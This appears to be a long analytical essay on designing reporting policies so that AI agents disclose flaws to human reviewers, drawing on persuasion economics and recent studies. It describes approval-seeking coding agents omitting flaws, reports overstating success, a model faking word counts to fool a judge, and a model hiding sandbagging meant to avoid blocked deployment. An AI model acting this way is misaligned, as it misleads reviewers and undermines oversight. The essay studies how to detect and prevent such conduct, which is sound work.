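The assessor should test the model with the instructions, tools and prompts it will have in use. For a coding agent, she can plant known flaws in ordinary-looking changes and test each change with three versions of the prompt. The first doesn't mention merges, the second uses the deployer's real instructions, and the third also gives the reward for each possible report. She then counts how often the report omits the flaw.

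Because the versions differ only in the incentive, the difference between their omission counts reflects strategic omission rather than brevity or weak testing. The version with explicit payoffs may show what the agent would do after further training had taught it which reports get merged. Detecting a rise in omissions from 5 to 15 percent takes about 140 changes per version, while detecting a rise from 1 to 3 percent takes about 770.

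The decoder error shows why she should score the raw text by a simple rule, such as whether the report names the planted flaw, before using any automated judge. She should also avoid using a language model in place of the human reader. In some conditions of *TourMart*, a simulated customer running on Llama accepted every offer that came with plain factual text, so its choices were a poor measure of how informative the text was. When the agent reports on its own actions, she can ask it what information it used and compare the answer with its logs.

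The result can be compared directly with a proposed commitment. If the unbound agent reports every safe change correctly and calls a share x of the unsafe ones "safe", a reviewer who believes it is right 100 − 70x times in 100. She is right 90 times under the lenient policy and 70 times under the agent's preferred policy, so the first helps her only if x is above 1/7 and the second only if x is above 3/7. If the unbound agent calls one unsafe change in twenty "safe", she is right 96.5 times in 100 on average, and binding it to either policy would harm her.

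The assessor should repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model, the deployer changes its instructions, or either of them trains it on readers' ratings or decisions. Between tests, a rising share of favourable reports is a warning sign if the number of faults later found in the merged code does not fall.

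## Other means: rival AIs, fixed responses and payments

Binding the coding agent to full disclosure raises the reviewer's correct decisions from 70 in 100 to all 100, but the deployer has to set the policy and make the agent follow it. A deployer that buys the agent from another company may be unable to do either. It can instead add a second AI, have the reviewer commit to her response before the agent picks a policy, or make somebody pay when a report proves wrong. The calculations for the code review and the clinic below are original.

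### An advocate and a critic

Suppose the deployer adds a critic that scores 1 whenever the reviewer rejects a change, while the agent still scores 1 whenever she merges it. Each AI chooses a reporting policy and commits to it, and the reviewer reads both reports.

Either AI can commit to full disclosure, after which the reviewer merges exactly the 30 safe changes whatever the other reports. Neither AI can do worse than that in equilibrium, so she merges 30 changes. If the critic's policy left some unsafe changes looking possibly safe, the agent could report "safe" for every safe change and for a tiny fraction of the unsafe ones. With a small enough fraction, she would merge every "safe" change that the critic hadn't ruled out, and the agent would get more than 30 merges. The critic can prevent this only by disclosing everything, so the reviewer is right about all 100 changes.

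This depends on both AIs being committed to their policies. Without those commitments, the agent would call every change safe and the critic would call every change unsafe, so the deployer would be right 70 times, the same as with no reports. With a rival AI, the deployer no longer has to choose the policy, but something must still hold each AI to the policy it picks.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) proved a general result of this kind, which Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) summarise in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*. If the reader sees every report, adding committed senders cannot reduce the information she gets. Li and Norman (2018) showed that this can fail if any of the result's assumptions does not hold. Even when they all hold, she may not get more information. For example, if the deployer added a second approval-seeking agent instead of a critic, the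 first could keep its preferred policy and the second could stay silent. Both would get 60 merges, the most either could get, and the reviewer would still be right only 70 times.

### Rivals whose biases offset each other

Commercial rivals are seldom exact opposites. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give a condition that covers many of them. Let u(a, y) be the reader's payoff from decision a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) the payoff of AI number i. The condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

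| Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε for every a and y.

Some weighted average of the AIs' payoffs must therefore be within ε of the reader's payoff, though no single AI's payoff needs to be. The set of all weighted averages of the AIs' payoffs is called their convex hull.

Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with medical assistants sponsored by drug companies. Suppose that of 100 patients, 40 do better on drug A and 60 on drug B, and each drug's maker sponsors one assistant. The doctor scores 1 for each right prescription. Each assistant also scores 1 for each right prescription, plus 2 whenever the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Each assistant therefore scores more when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug, even to patients who need the other one. But exactly one assistant gets the 2 points for each patient, so the average of their payoffs is the doctor's score plus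 1, and ε is 0.

If the assistant for A were the only one, it would commit to recommending A for the 40 patients who need it and for 40 who don't. The doctor would prescribe correctly 60 times, the same as if she prescribed B to everyone. If the assistant for B were the only one, it would say nothing.

If both assistants compete, the doctor is right every time. Under full disclosure, the assistant for A gets 100 + 2 × 40 = 180 and the assistant for B gets 100 + 2 × 60 = 220. Either assistant could produce this outcome by disclosing everything, so in equilibrium neither gets less, and their total is at least 400. If the doctor is right R times, their total is 2R + 200, however she divides her prescriptions. That total reaches 400 only if R is 100.

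Collina and colleagues prove the general version by the same addition. If a perfectly aligned AI could lead the reader to her best decision, then in every equilibrium among the competing AIs she gets at least what she would get from that AI, minus 2ε. They treat a model's fixed weights as its commitment, since a deployed model answers by the same rule until its developer changes it.

The developers must also respond to each other. If each assistant commits as though it were alone, the doctor gets a misleading report about A and nothing about B, and is right 60 times. Collina and colleagues give a court example with the same outcome. The payoffs of a prosecutor and a defence attorney add up exactly to the judge's, but if each lawyer ignores the other, the judge gets 5/3 instead of 2. She could get 5/3 by convicting everyone without hearing from either lawyer.

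A group of AIs can fail the condition and still serve the reader. The advocate and the critic care only about the decision, so any mix of their payoffs is the same whether the change is safe or unsafe. That mix must differ from the reviewer's payoff by at least 1/2 in some case, so a bound of 2ε guarantees nothing. Yet the critic still discloses everything.

### Does the condition hold for real models?

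Collina and colleagues tested it by having GPT-4.1 write 100 rewordings of a prompt, each an imperfect attempt at the same values. GPT-4.1-mini then used each version to rate 1,000 moral scenarios and, in a second test, films. The best weighted mix of the versions had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single version on the moral scenarios, and over 70 percent less on the films. The simple average did worse than the best single version on films, so the improvement there depended on the weights.

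These results support the condition only loosely. The theorem requires a limit on the largest error over all decisions and states, but the experiment measured the average error. In the moral test, the "human" was the same model with the original prompt. Most importantly, a model given a reworded prompt is different from one built by a developer with something to sell. The researchers also computed equilibria for markets of up to six AIs. The reader always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most cases gained significantly when a second AI was added.

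Training errors can cancel out across many models that try to serve the reader, if each model's payoffs are right on average and their errors are independent. Collina and colleagues calculate how many models this takes. For the code review, with two states and two decisions, their formula gives 254 models to be 95 percent sure of an ε of 0.1, which still allows a loss of 0.2. The formula is cautious, so fewer might be enough. But models that learn from similar data and similar user ratings probably err in the same direction, and adding more models would not cancel a preference for approval that they all share.

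### Choosing one adviser

Reading several reports takes time, and a reader may do better by reading only one. In another version of the game, Collina and colleagues let her test every AI first and then use the one that gives her the highest expected payoff. The 2ε bound still holds, and it no longer requires that a perfectly aligned AI could lead her to her best decision.

Gradwohl and colleagues show that a policymaker can decide far better by choosing between two experts than by hearing both. A policy is equally likely to be good or bad, and both experts know which. Each almost always wants it adopted, but has a small chance, say 1 percent, of wanting whatever the policymaker wants. If she hears both experts, there is an equilibrium in which she adopts a bad policy unless at least one of them is unbiased, and she is right about 51 percent of the time. If she must pick one expert after comparing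 their announced reporting policies, she is right every time in every equilibrium.

This result depends on the small chance that an expert's interest matches hers. If the expert she was about to pick held something back, the other could copy that expert's policy but report honestly in the rare cases where its own interest matched hers. It would lose nothing by doing so, and she would switch to it. If both experts are certain to be biased, neither can improve on the other's policy in this way without losing something, and they can keep the whole gain.

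The same competition can leave the experts worse off if they commit. Gradwohl and colleagues describe a regulator who wants to restrict e-cigarettes only if they increase smoking among the young. One expert cares about lung cancer and the other about which sex smokes more, so each agrees with the regulator's ideal decision only 40 percent of the time.

| | Regulator's payoff | Expert's payoff |
|---|---|---|
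| No commitment, uninformative reports | 0.5 | 0.5 each |
| One expert, committed | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Two experts, both committed, regulator picks one | 1 | 0.4 each |

A lone expert gains 0.4 from commitment. With two experts, each can outdo the other by promising slightly more information, and this competition stops only at full disclosure. Without commitment, neither expert could make a credible promise.

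Real readers compare AIs on test samples, so the bidding may stop earlier. An AI has little reason to offer an improvement that the reader's tests cannot detect.

### Competition for readers who differ

A single committed AI that tailors its reports to each reader can leave every reader no better off than she would be without it. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) finds that when AIs compete, tailoring instead protects readers, and requiring the same report for everyone can hurt them.

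In a small example of their construction, a fault lies in one of ten components, all equally likely. Each of two teams earns 1 for naming the right component or 0.2 for rolling the release back. The first AI scores 1 if the first team finds the fault and 2 if the second team rolls back. The second AI's scoring reverses the teams. If each AI must give both teams the same report, both AIs can stay silent in equilibrium. The teams then roll back and each AI scores 2, whereas revealing the fault would earn it 1. If the AIs can write to each team separately, the first AI tells the first team where the fault is, and the second AI tells the second team. Both teams then earn 1, and each AI scores 1.

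The general theorem requires a version of the convex-hull condition to hold for each reader, and each reader must see the policies offered to her. It protects her only up to the information the competing AIs have in common, so an AI can still withhold what only it knows. When a new reader with unusual preferences arrives, existing readers keep their guarantee if the AIs tailor their reports to each reader, but can lose it if everyone gets the same report. In one example from Collina and colleagues, an AI falls silent to influence a newcomer, and the original reader's payoff drops from 1 to 2/3.

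### Shared biases and secret agreements

These results assume that each AI pursues its own payoff. They might not hold if the AIs made an agreement or if one developer owned both, though some groups of AIs have more reason to agree than others.

In the clinic, the assistants' total is 2R + 200, which is highest when the doctor is always right, so no agreement can leave both of them better off than full disclosure. The same is true of any group that meets the convex-hull condition exactly with a positive weight on every AI. The regulator's experts, by contrast, would both gain by agreeing to say nothing, since each would get 0.5 instead of 0.4.

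Before relying on rival AIs, an assessor can write down their payoffs and check whether any pattern of reporting is better for every AI than full disclosure. If there is one, it matters more that the AIs have separate developers and separate channels to the reader. She should also plant flaws and count how often both AIs miss the same one. If each misses 10 percent of them independently, both should miss about 1 percent. If both miss close to 10 percent, the second AI catches almost nothing that the first one missed.

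### A response fixed in advance

The reviewer can also commit. Suppose the deployer sets up the code repository to accept the agent's changes only under a reporting policy whose "safe" reports are true at least 90 percent of the time. An agent that picks its own committed policy will then report "safe" for the 30 safe changes and about 3 unsafe ones, and the reviewer is right about 97 times in 100. She needs only 50 percent confidence to merge, but she gains by committing to the 90 percent threshold.

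The rule works only if she can't depart from it. After a "safe" report that is 80 percent reliable, she would rather merge than reject, and an agent that expects her to merge anyway has no reason to meet the 90 percent standard. It also works only if the agent keeps to a policy, because an unbound agent would call everything safe and get nothing merged.

If the agent can prove its claims, the reader may need no commitment. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A Study in the Pragmatics of Persuasion*, studied a listener who accepts or refuses a request after seeing evidence that the speaker cannot fake. They proved that she would always want to follow her best rule even if she had not committed to it. Sher (2011) extended the result to decisions with more than two options, under a concavity condition on the payoffs.

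But the reviewer may not end up following a rule she would be willing to follow. In the earlier quick-test example, she could reach a good equilibrium or a bad one, depending on what evidence she had come to expect. Announcing "no merge without full proof" beforehand determines which one she gets.

With several AIs, fixing the reader's response can matter even when each AI keeps to its policy. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies senders who each know only their own part of the state. Suppose two agents each offer a patch for the same bug, and the reviewer can merge one or neither. She scores 1 for merging a good patch and −1 for merging a bad one. Each agent scores 1 if she merges its patch. The four combinations of good and bad patches are equally likely.

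If both agents are honest and she tosses a coin when both fixes are good, each agent gets 37.5 merges per 100 bugs. But if the first agent calls its fix good every time, she merges that fix whenever the second one is bad, because the first still has a 1/2 chance of being good. The first agent then gets 50 merges per 100 bugs, so honesty isn't an equilibrium.

Teja and colleagues have her commit beforehand to a randomised response. She merges the first fix with a probability equal to her belief that it is the only good one plus half her belief that both are good, and does the same for the second. The agent that exaggerates now gets 25 merges when the second fix is bad and 12.5 when it is good, a total of 37.5 again. Honest reporting becomes an equilibrium, and she scores 75, the maximum possible.

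A weakness of this response is that each agent gets 37.5 merges whatever it reports. If both reports were useless, she would merge 75 fixes, half of them bad, and score 0. Teja and colleagues acknowledge that they guarantee only that a truthful equilibrium exists. Their conditions also allow her to be harsher when in doubt, for example by halving the probability of a merge unless she is certain. Exaggerating would then cut the first agent's merges to about 19. But she is never certain when the agents' tests are imperfect, so she would also lose half of the good fixes.

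### Payments instead of policies

A shopkeeper who promises a refund for a defective product can recommend it more believably, because a bad sale now costs money. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) analyses such promises. Before the state is drawn, one or both sides commit to payments that depend on the receiver's decision and on the state, which somebody verifies later. The money can go to the other side or be burned, meaning that nobody receives it. The sender can still say anything.

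The unbound coding agent gains 1 from every merge. Suppose its developer must pay a third party a fine of 2 for every unsafe change the reviewer merges, and trains the agent to treat the fine as its own loss. The agent now loses 1 on balance when an unsafe change is merged, so it reports such changes honestly. The reviewer merges only the 30 safe changes, and the developer never pays the fine.

The fine shouldn't go to the reviewer. If she collected 2 for every unsafe merge and valued a right decision at 1, she would merge the changes that the agent called unsafe.

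The result also depends on who designs the payments.

| Per 100 changes | Merged | Unsafe and merged | Agent's payoff | Reviewer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Fine of 2 for each unsafe merge | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| The same fine, applied by a private lottery to 4 changes in 7 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| Agent's developer pays the reviewer 0.4 for every merge | 100 | 70 | 60 | 70 |

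In the lottery, the agent learns privately whether the fine applies to a change, and the reviewer knows only the odds. The agent reports an unsafe change as "safe" when the fine doesn't apply, which is 3 times in 7. This is the same policy it would have committed to. Geffner proves that, in general, with private lotteries and burned payments, the sender's best payoff equals what it could get by committing to a reporting policy. A warranty with exclusions can work like the lottery if the agent knows which flaws are excluded.

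The last row is worse for users. The developer pays the reviewer to accept everything, so 70 unsafe changes go through, while her payoff stays at 70.

Payments from the reader are more expensive. To make the agent admit each flaw, she would have to pay it about 1 for every unsafe change it reported, or 70 per 100 changes, for a gain of 30 right decisions. Geffner finds that a receiver who alone commits to payments cannot guarantee herself more than she would get without information. If both sides commit at the same time, their combined payoff can fall below that of every equilibrium without payments. If the receiver commits first and the sender follows, at least one equilibrium always has the highest possible combined payoff, though others may be worse.

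The fine must also allow for flaws that nobody finds. If only one unsafe merge in four is discovered, the fine must exceed four times the gain from a merge to deter the agent. For a flaw that could ruin the customer, the required fine may be more than the developer can pay.

### What each arrangement asks of the deployer

| Arrangement | What the deployer must supply | When it beats binding one AI |
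|---|---|---|
| Rival AIs | At least two AIs with offsetting biases, each kept to some policy, and a reader who can compare them | The deployer can't dictate any developer's policy but can choose between developers |
| Fixed response | A merge rule that reviewers can't waive, and an agent that keeps to a policy or can prove its claims | The deployer controls the merge process but not the agent |
| Payments | A later check on merged changes, and a developer who can pay and who trains the agent on the penalty | Flaws come to light eventually, but nobody can audit how the agent reports |

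Where the deployer controls the agent and can test it with planted flaws, binding it to full disclosure is simpler than any of these. It is less attractive if the binding is unreliable. At a credibility of 0.8, the reviewer made 86 right decisions in 100 with the fully disclosing agent, while a working fine would let her make all 100 correctly without any promise about what the agent reports. The fine can also support the promise, since a developer who pays for unsafe merges has a reason to keep the agent's credibility high.

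## Choosing the policy: full disclosure or less

A deployer that can hold an AI to a reporting policy still has to choose the policy. Most of the harm from commitment in the earlier examples arose because the AI or its developer chose it. If the deployer chooses instead, full disclosure is the natural default, and the objections to it differ in whose interests they serve.

### Four policies for the coding agent

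The table compares four policies in the code review, where 30 of every 100 changes are safe and the reviewer is right about 70 of the 100 without reports.

| Policy | Unsafe changes merged | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's favourite | 30 | 70 |
| A ban on false statements, with silences the agent can plan | 30 | 70 |
| A guaranteed floor of 90 right decisions | 10 | 90 |
| Full disclosure | 0 | 100 |

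A ban on false claims does no better than the agent's favourite policy, because a committed agent can comply by staying silent about 30 safe changes and 30 unsafe ones.

A floor sets the required result but lets the agent choose the wording. An agent that seeks approval will use all of that freedom, so each floor allows a specific number of false reports.

| Floor on right decisions | Unsafe changes called "safe" | "Safe" reports that are true |
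|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 of 70 | 60% |
| 90 | 10 of 70 | 75% |
| 95 | 5 of 70 | 86% |
| 99 | 1 of 70 | 97% |

The bank reviewer, who merges only when she is 90 percent sure, would need a floor of about 97.

Floors also stop working when the proportion of safe changes shifts. If only 10 changes in 100 are safe, a reviewer who rejects everything is right 90 times, so a floor of 90 correct decisions doesn't constrain the agent. A reliability floor, which requires at least three quarters of "safe" reports to be true, still works in this case. The agent can mislabel only about 3 of the 90 unsafe changes as safe, so the reviewer is right about 97 times. But if 60 changes in 100 are safe, the reviewer merges everything when she gets no report, and the agent can meet the reliability floor by never reporting. She is then right 60 times. The deployer would need both floors, or a rule that nobody merges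 a change without a "safe" report.

### The case for full disclosure

Blackwell's result implies that no policy serves a lone reader better than full disclosure, provided reading takes her no time or effort and nobody else reacts to what she learns. This holds for both the bank reviewer and the reviewer of prototypes, so the deployer doesn't need to know who will read the reports.

Full disclosure also needs no randomised reports and no recalculation when the share of safe changes shifts. The agent's preferred policy randomly reports 3 in 7 unsafe changes as "safe", which is best for the agent only while 30 percent of changes are safe. If that share fell to 20 percent, only 37 percent of "safe" reports under the same policy would be true, and the reviewer would reject every change. To get changes approved again, the agent would have to cut its false reports to one in four unsafe changes.

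Developers who want commitment power will often resist a policy that rules out randomised reports, because a sender that gains from commitment usually wants to randomise, as Kamenica and Lin proved.

Breaches are also easier to define under full disclosure, because the agent has broken its policy if its log records a flaw that its report omits. Suppose an agent bound to full disclosure calls one unsafe change in seven "safe". An assessor who plants 20 flaws has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false label. If the policy allowed one in seven, she would need to plant about a hundred flaws to have the same chance of showing that an agent was mislabelling two in seven. She must still distinguish concealment from ignorance, since an agent can't report a flaw that its tests missed.

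Finally, the deployer can choose full disclosure without knowing what the AI is steered towards. A tiny change in the triage tool's reward for a test could switch its preferred policy from full disclosure to a useless one, and an assessor is unlikely to measure an AI's aims that precisely.

Disclosure reduces approvals, and developers may object to it for that reason. The coding agent gets 30 merges instead of 60, but the 30 it loses are all unsafe, so the objection holds only from the sender's point of view.

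### Readers with limited attention

A reader may not read everything an AI discloses. Suppose a log has 200 entries, one of which records a serious failure, and the reviewer reads only the first ten. If the entries are in random order, she has a 5 percent chance of seeing the failure. She will see it if the AI puts the most serious entries first and miss it if the AI puts them last. All three logs disclose everything, so the order of the entries is also a reporting policy, and the deployer should set it too.

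Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Optimal Attention Management*, study whether a sender who cares only about the quality of the reader's decision should leave things out. In their model, the reader also cares about the effort of attending to the information. They find that full disclosure is best when there are only two possible states, such as safe and unsafe. With three or more, the reader chooses which distinctions to learn, and she may choose badly from the sender's point of view.

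An example with invented numbers illustrates their result. A server setting is equally likely to be one step too low, right, or one step too high. An operator adjusts it by up to one step either way, and her loss is the square of her error. Learning adds 0.6 times the squared distance between her beliefs before and after to that loss.

Under full disclosure, she learns enough to rule out "too high" or "too low" but doesn't pick out the settings that are right, so she moves every setting by two thirds of a step and loses 0.222 on average. Suppose instead that the tool reports about one wrong setting in 15 as right. She is then slightly less certain after a report of "right", so the report takes less attention to absorb, and attending to all three reports becomes just worthwhile. Her average loss from errors falls to 0.045.

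However, attending to the reports takes her more effort. Counting that effort, her total loss is 0.396, compared with 0.356 under full disclosure. Withholding can't reduce her total loss, because a reader who can choose what to attend to can always ignore whatever a fuller report adds. The case for withholding therefore rests on its benefit to the people who depend on the server, and the operator herself would choose full disclosure. A deployer might reasonably side with the users, but it should not claim to be withholding information for the operator's sake.

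*Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) models a reader who needs effort to understand the sender's message. A well-meaning sender gives only a plain recommendation in the extreme cases, where the stakes are greatest and the right decision is clear, and full information in the cases in between. The reader then looks harder at the in-between cases and makes better decisions overall. Even this sender gains from committing to a policy, because it would otherwise exaggerate.

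A sender whose aims differ from the reader's may add detail to distract them. Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* gives the example of an online retailer that increases revenue by distracting shoppers with detail so that they buy more low-quality products. A coding agent could bury a failed test in the same way. A deployer that relaxes full disclosure to save the reader's attention should therefore write the rules for the shorter report itself rather than leave them to the agent.

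Courts also decide how much evidence to disclose to jurors. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei cite Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012), who give examples in which excluding some evidence leads jurors to examine the rest better and make fewer sentencing errors. But a judge who excludes evidence has seen it. The closest equivalent for an AI is a short report with a complete record that the reader can open, which saves her attention and lets her check what the report left out.

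### When other people respond to what the reader knows

Roesler and Szentes (2017) showed in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing* that a buyer can do better with less information if the seller sets the price knowing how well informed the buyer will be.

Suppose a software licence is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4 to a buyer, and the buyer's purchasing assistant learns which. The seller knows the assistant's policy but doesn't see its reports. Under full disclosure, a price of 4 sells half the time and earns 2 on average, while a price of 1 earns only 1. The seller charges 4 and the buyer gains nothing. Now suppose that, of 100 licences, the assistant reports "worth 4" for only 25 of the 50 valuable ones and says nothing definite about the other 75, which are worth 2 on average. A price of 4 now sells a quarter of the time and earns 1 on average, while a price of 2 always sells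 and earns 2. The seller charges 2, and the buyer gains 0.5 on average.

This is a real argument for withholding information for the reader's benefit, but it works only if the assistant's commitment is binding. With the price at 2, she would gain 1 if the assistant secretly told her everything, and a seller who suspected this would go back to charging 4. The argument doesn't apply to the code reviewer, because nobody sets terms for her based on what she knows.

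Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, described a different harm from disclosure. Suppose two firms each hold 100, and one of them, with equal chances, will lose everything. If they agree to share the loss, each is sure to end up with 50. If an AI reports which firm will lose before they sign, the other firm won't sign. Before the report, then, each firm has an even chance of ending with 0 or 100, and two cautious firms would both prefer that the AI stay quiet. The deployer can avoid this harm and still disclose everything by delaying the report until the firms have signed.

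### An agent that stops looking

An agent that must disclose what it knows has a reason to learn less. Suppose 60 of every 100 changes are safe, so without a report the reviewer merges them all. The agent could run a deep test that finds all 40 flaws, and could repair half of them.

| Per 100 changes | Merged | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 | 60 |
| Test, and the agent must disclose | 80 | 100 |
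| Test, and the agent may keep the results to itself | 100 | 80 |

An approval-seeking agent that must disclose its test results prefers not to run the test, so the reviewer is right 60 times. If the agent could keep the results to itself, it would lose nothing by testing, and a small reward for working code would lead it to test, making the reviewer right 80 times. Secrecy can therefore help the reader when the agent controls its own search.

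The deployer can do better by taking that control away from the agent. If the deployer runs the test on every change and requires the agent to report the results, the reviewer is right 100 times. Where the deployer can't specify the search, as in open-ended research, it can require the agent to report which checks it considered but skipped. The reader can then treat a missing check as bad news.

### Information that harms third parties

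A complete log may contain a customer's medical records, a password or working instructions for an attack. Disclosing these can harm people other than the reader. Her score doesn't include that harm, but it is a good reason to limit what the AI discloses.

Readers often do not need the dangerous detail to make a decision. A reviewer who reads that an overlong input lets an outsider take over the login service will reject the change whether or not she sees the exploit code. An engineer who has to fix the flaw may need that code, so the deployer can give only the engineer access to it.

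If the AI decides what to withhold, it can plan its redactions to hide flaws, as it can with other omissions. The deployer can reduce this risk by listing the protected categories in advance and requiring the AI to mark every omission with its category. Somebody cleared to see the originals should check a sample of the omissions. The reviewer can also look at how the redacted changes turn out. If 30 percent of all changes are safe but only 10 percent of the redacted ones are, the AI is probably hiding flaws.

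### What full disclosure means for a long log

In the code review, full disclosure takes one word. But when a coding agent has worked for hours and run hundreds of commands, its deployer could use "full disclosure" to mean handing over the complete record, summarizing everything that matters, or answering any question the reader asks.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each of these conveys. The researchers had agents work on 37 reported bugs from real software projects and wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened during the work, such as which attempts had failed and which risks remained. A language model then answered the same questions using different material each time.

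| Source of the answers | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's own reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The complete record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked | 93.6% |

Some of the information missing from the reports was important. On 125 questions that two models independently judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions, answers based on the reports were correct 55 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for answers based on the complete record. In one case, an agent noticed that a change could crash a website for some users who changed their password and then returned on another device, but its progress reports didn't convey this.

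The agent could answer almost any question, but a supervisor who has never heard of a failure won't ask about it, so answering on request is a poor form of full disclosure on its own. The complete record omits nothing, but the terminal output alone averaged about 25,000 characters, four times the length of the reports.

Better summaries help somewhat. When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the reports at the same length with access to the full record, correct answers rose by about 8 points. Adding evidence about an event that the report had described too thinly raised correct answers by 19 points, while only mentioning the event made no difference. The 19-point figure is probably too high because the evidence was chosen with the answers in view. In a separate test, adding an ordinary summary barely helped. Adding one that covered the kinds of facts reports tend to lose raised the score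 from about 51 to 69 percent, but it was more than three times as long.

These figures are limited because models wrote and graded the questions, no human supervisor took part, and the researchers kept only questions that the complete record could at least partly answer. Still, a deployer that wants full disclosure should probably preserve the complete record where the agent can't edit it, and require a summary that gives evidence for each failure and open risk. The reader can move between the two by asking questions.

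### Standards of truthfulness

A summary can also be wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work and found that 37 percent contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of 339 such claims that users had challenged, 69 percent overstated success. One agent added calls to a database set-up routine and told the user that this ensured the tables existed. The routine discarded every command because each began with a comment, so the user got the same errors after restarting the server.

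Correcting such a claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time. The 37 percent includes unsupported claims as well as false ones, so it is not a rate of lying. The agent with the database may not have known that its repair had failed.

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had already proposed a standard that avoids arguments about intent. Under it, AI systems should not produce "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The researchers wanted institutions to test systems against the standard before and after release, and warned that political interests might capture those institutions and use them for censorship.

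That warning matters less for reports on an agent's own work, because readers can settle most disputes by checking the agent's log. Yang and colleagues built an automatic checker that compares each claim with the records. Against human judgements of 419 reports, it scored 93 percent on a measure that balances missed problems against false alarms, about 13 points higher than a model simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The checker needs the records, which is another reason to preserve them.

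Developers have since published rules of conduct that ask their models to be honest, but a rule that only requires truthfulness still lets a model plan when to stay silent. Such a rule is the second policy in the first table, which leads to 70 right decisions when the agent is sophisticated. The students in the experiment by Fréchette and colleagues exploited silence less fully than a sophisticated agent would, but a deployer shouldn't count on the same restraint from an agent trained on merge decisions.

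### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to disclose its own failures. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a second output, called a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, including implicit ones, assesses whether the answer followed them, and names any uncertainties or judgement calls.

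A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. During training, a model that cheated on a test therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it, which removes one reason for an agent to hide what it knows. In the terms used earlier, the confession has its own payoff, so if the reward model can recognise the truth, the agent has an incentive to report honestly without a commitment.

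Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why the reward model need not be perfect. Suppose a model faces a hard programming task, where an honest attempt passes the tests 10 percent of the time and a trick passes 50 percent, so the trick earns more reward on average. If the model then denies the trick in its confession, it might again fool the judge half the time. But it can easily show how the trick worked, and if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward than denying it.

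OpenAI tested this by training a model against a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and it learned to print a false word count after each one, which fooled the judge more and more often. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

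Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average. OpenAI describes this as a share of all cases, but an assessor also needs the share of misbehaviour that goes unconfessed. That share would be 22 percent if the model had misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, and less than 6 percent if it had misbehaved in 80 percent.

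OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data for training. Most missed confessions occurred because the model did not recognise its mistake. Confessions report misbehaviour but do not prevent it.

A later training run improved confessions on most tests but appeared to make them worse on one. In that test, the model was told that a score above 50 percent would prevent its deployment. It often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid being blocked from deployment. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but the reason is the most important fact for a reader deciding whether to trust the model. They also concede that a model may answer honestly only about what the confession asks, and so miss problems nobody thought to ask about.

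The economic argument is weakest for subtle faults. Suppose a judge would notice a subtle omission in 1 case out of 100, but would misunderstand an honest explanation of it and mark the explanation wrong in 10 out of 100. The AI then does better by staying silent. Confession training should therefore work best for crude cheating, which is easy to prove, and less well for a slanted selection of results, where every item is true.

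### Other ways to build a self-report

Other researchers have changed the training method or separated the honest reporter from the working model. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) takes the first approach, training models to make occasional factual mistakes in simple question-answering and then admit them when asked. The habit carried over to tasks in which the researchers had instructed the models to pursue a hidden goal. Questioning the trained models detected hidden goals with a score of 0.98 out of 1 and recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the details, while the untrained model lied and scored 0. But the hidden goals came from instructions, which are probably easier to report than tendencies a model has picked up in training.

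*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that are active only during an audit, so training the reporter can't change how the working model behaves or reduce its abilities. The training also can't make the working model more candid, so the reader benefits only if somebody runs the audit and passes on the result.

A model can also confess falsely. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested models derived from 14 others with implanted quirks, and found that how often they confessed varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control model with a harmless teacher also confessed. Its account was specific and sounded sinister, but it matched none of the implanted quirks, and the details depended largely on the question.

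False confessions matter most when real misconduct is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports conceal something serious, and a model confesses in 95 percent of those cases and falsely in 5 percent of the others. It would make about 59 confessions, fewer than 10 of them true. A reader who rejected the work after every confession would discard about 50 sound pieces, and one who learned to ignore confessions would miss the true ones. The deployer can prevent both mistakes by requiring each confession to cite the part of the record that supports it, so that the reader can check it before acting.
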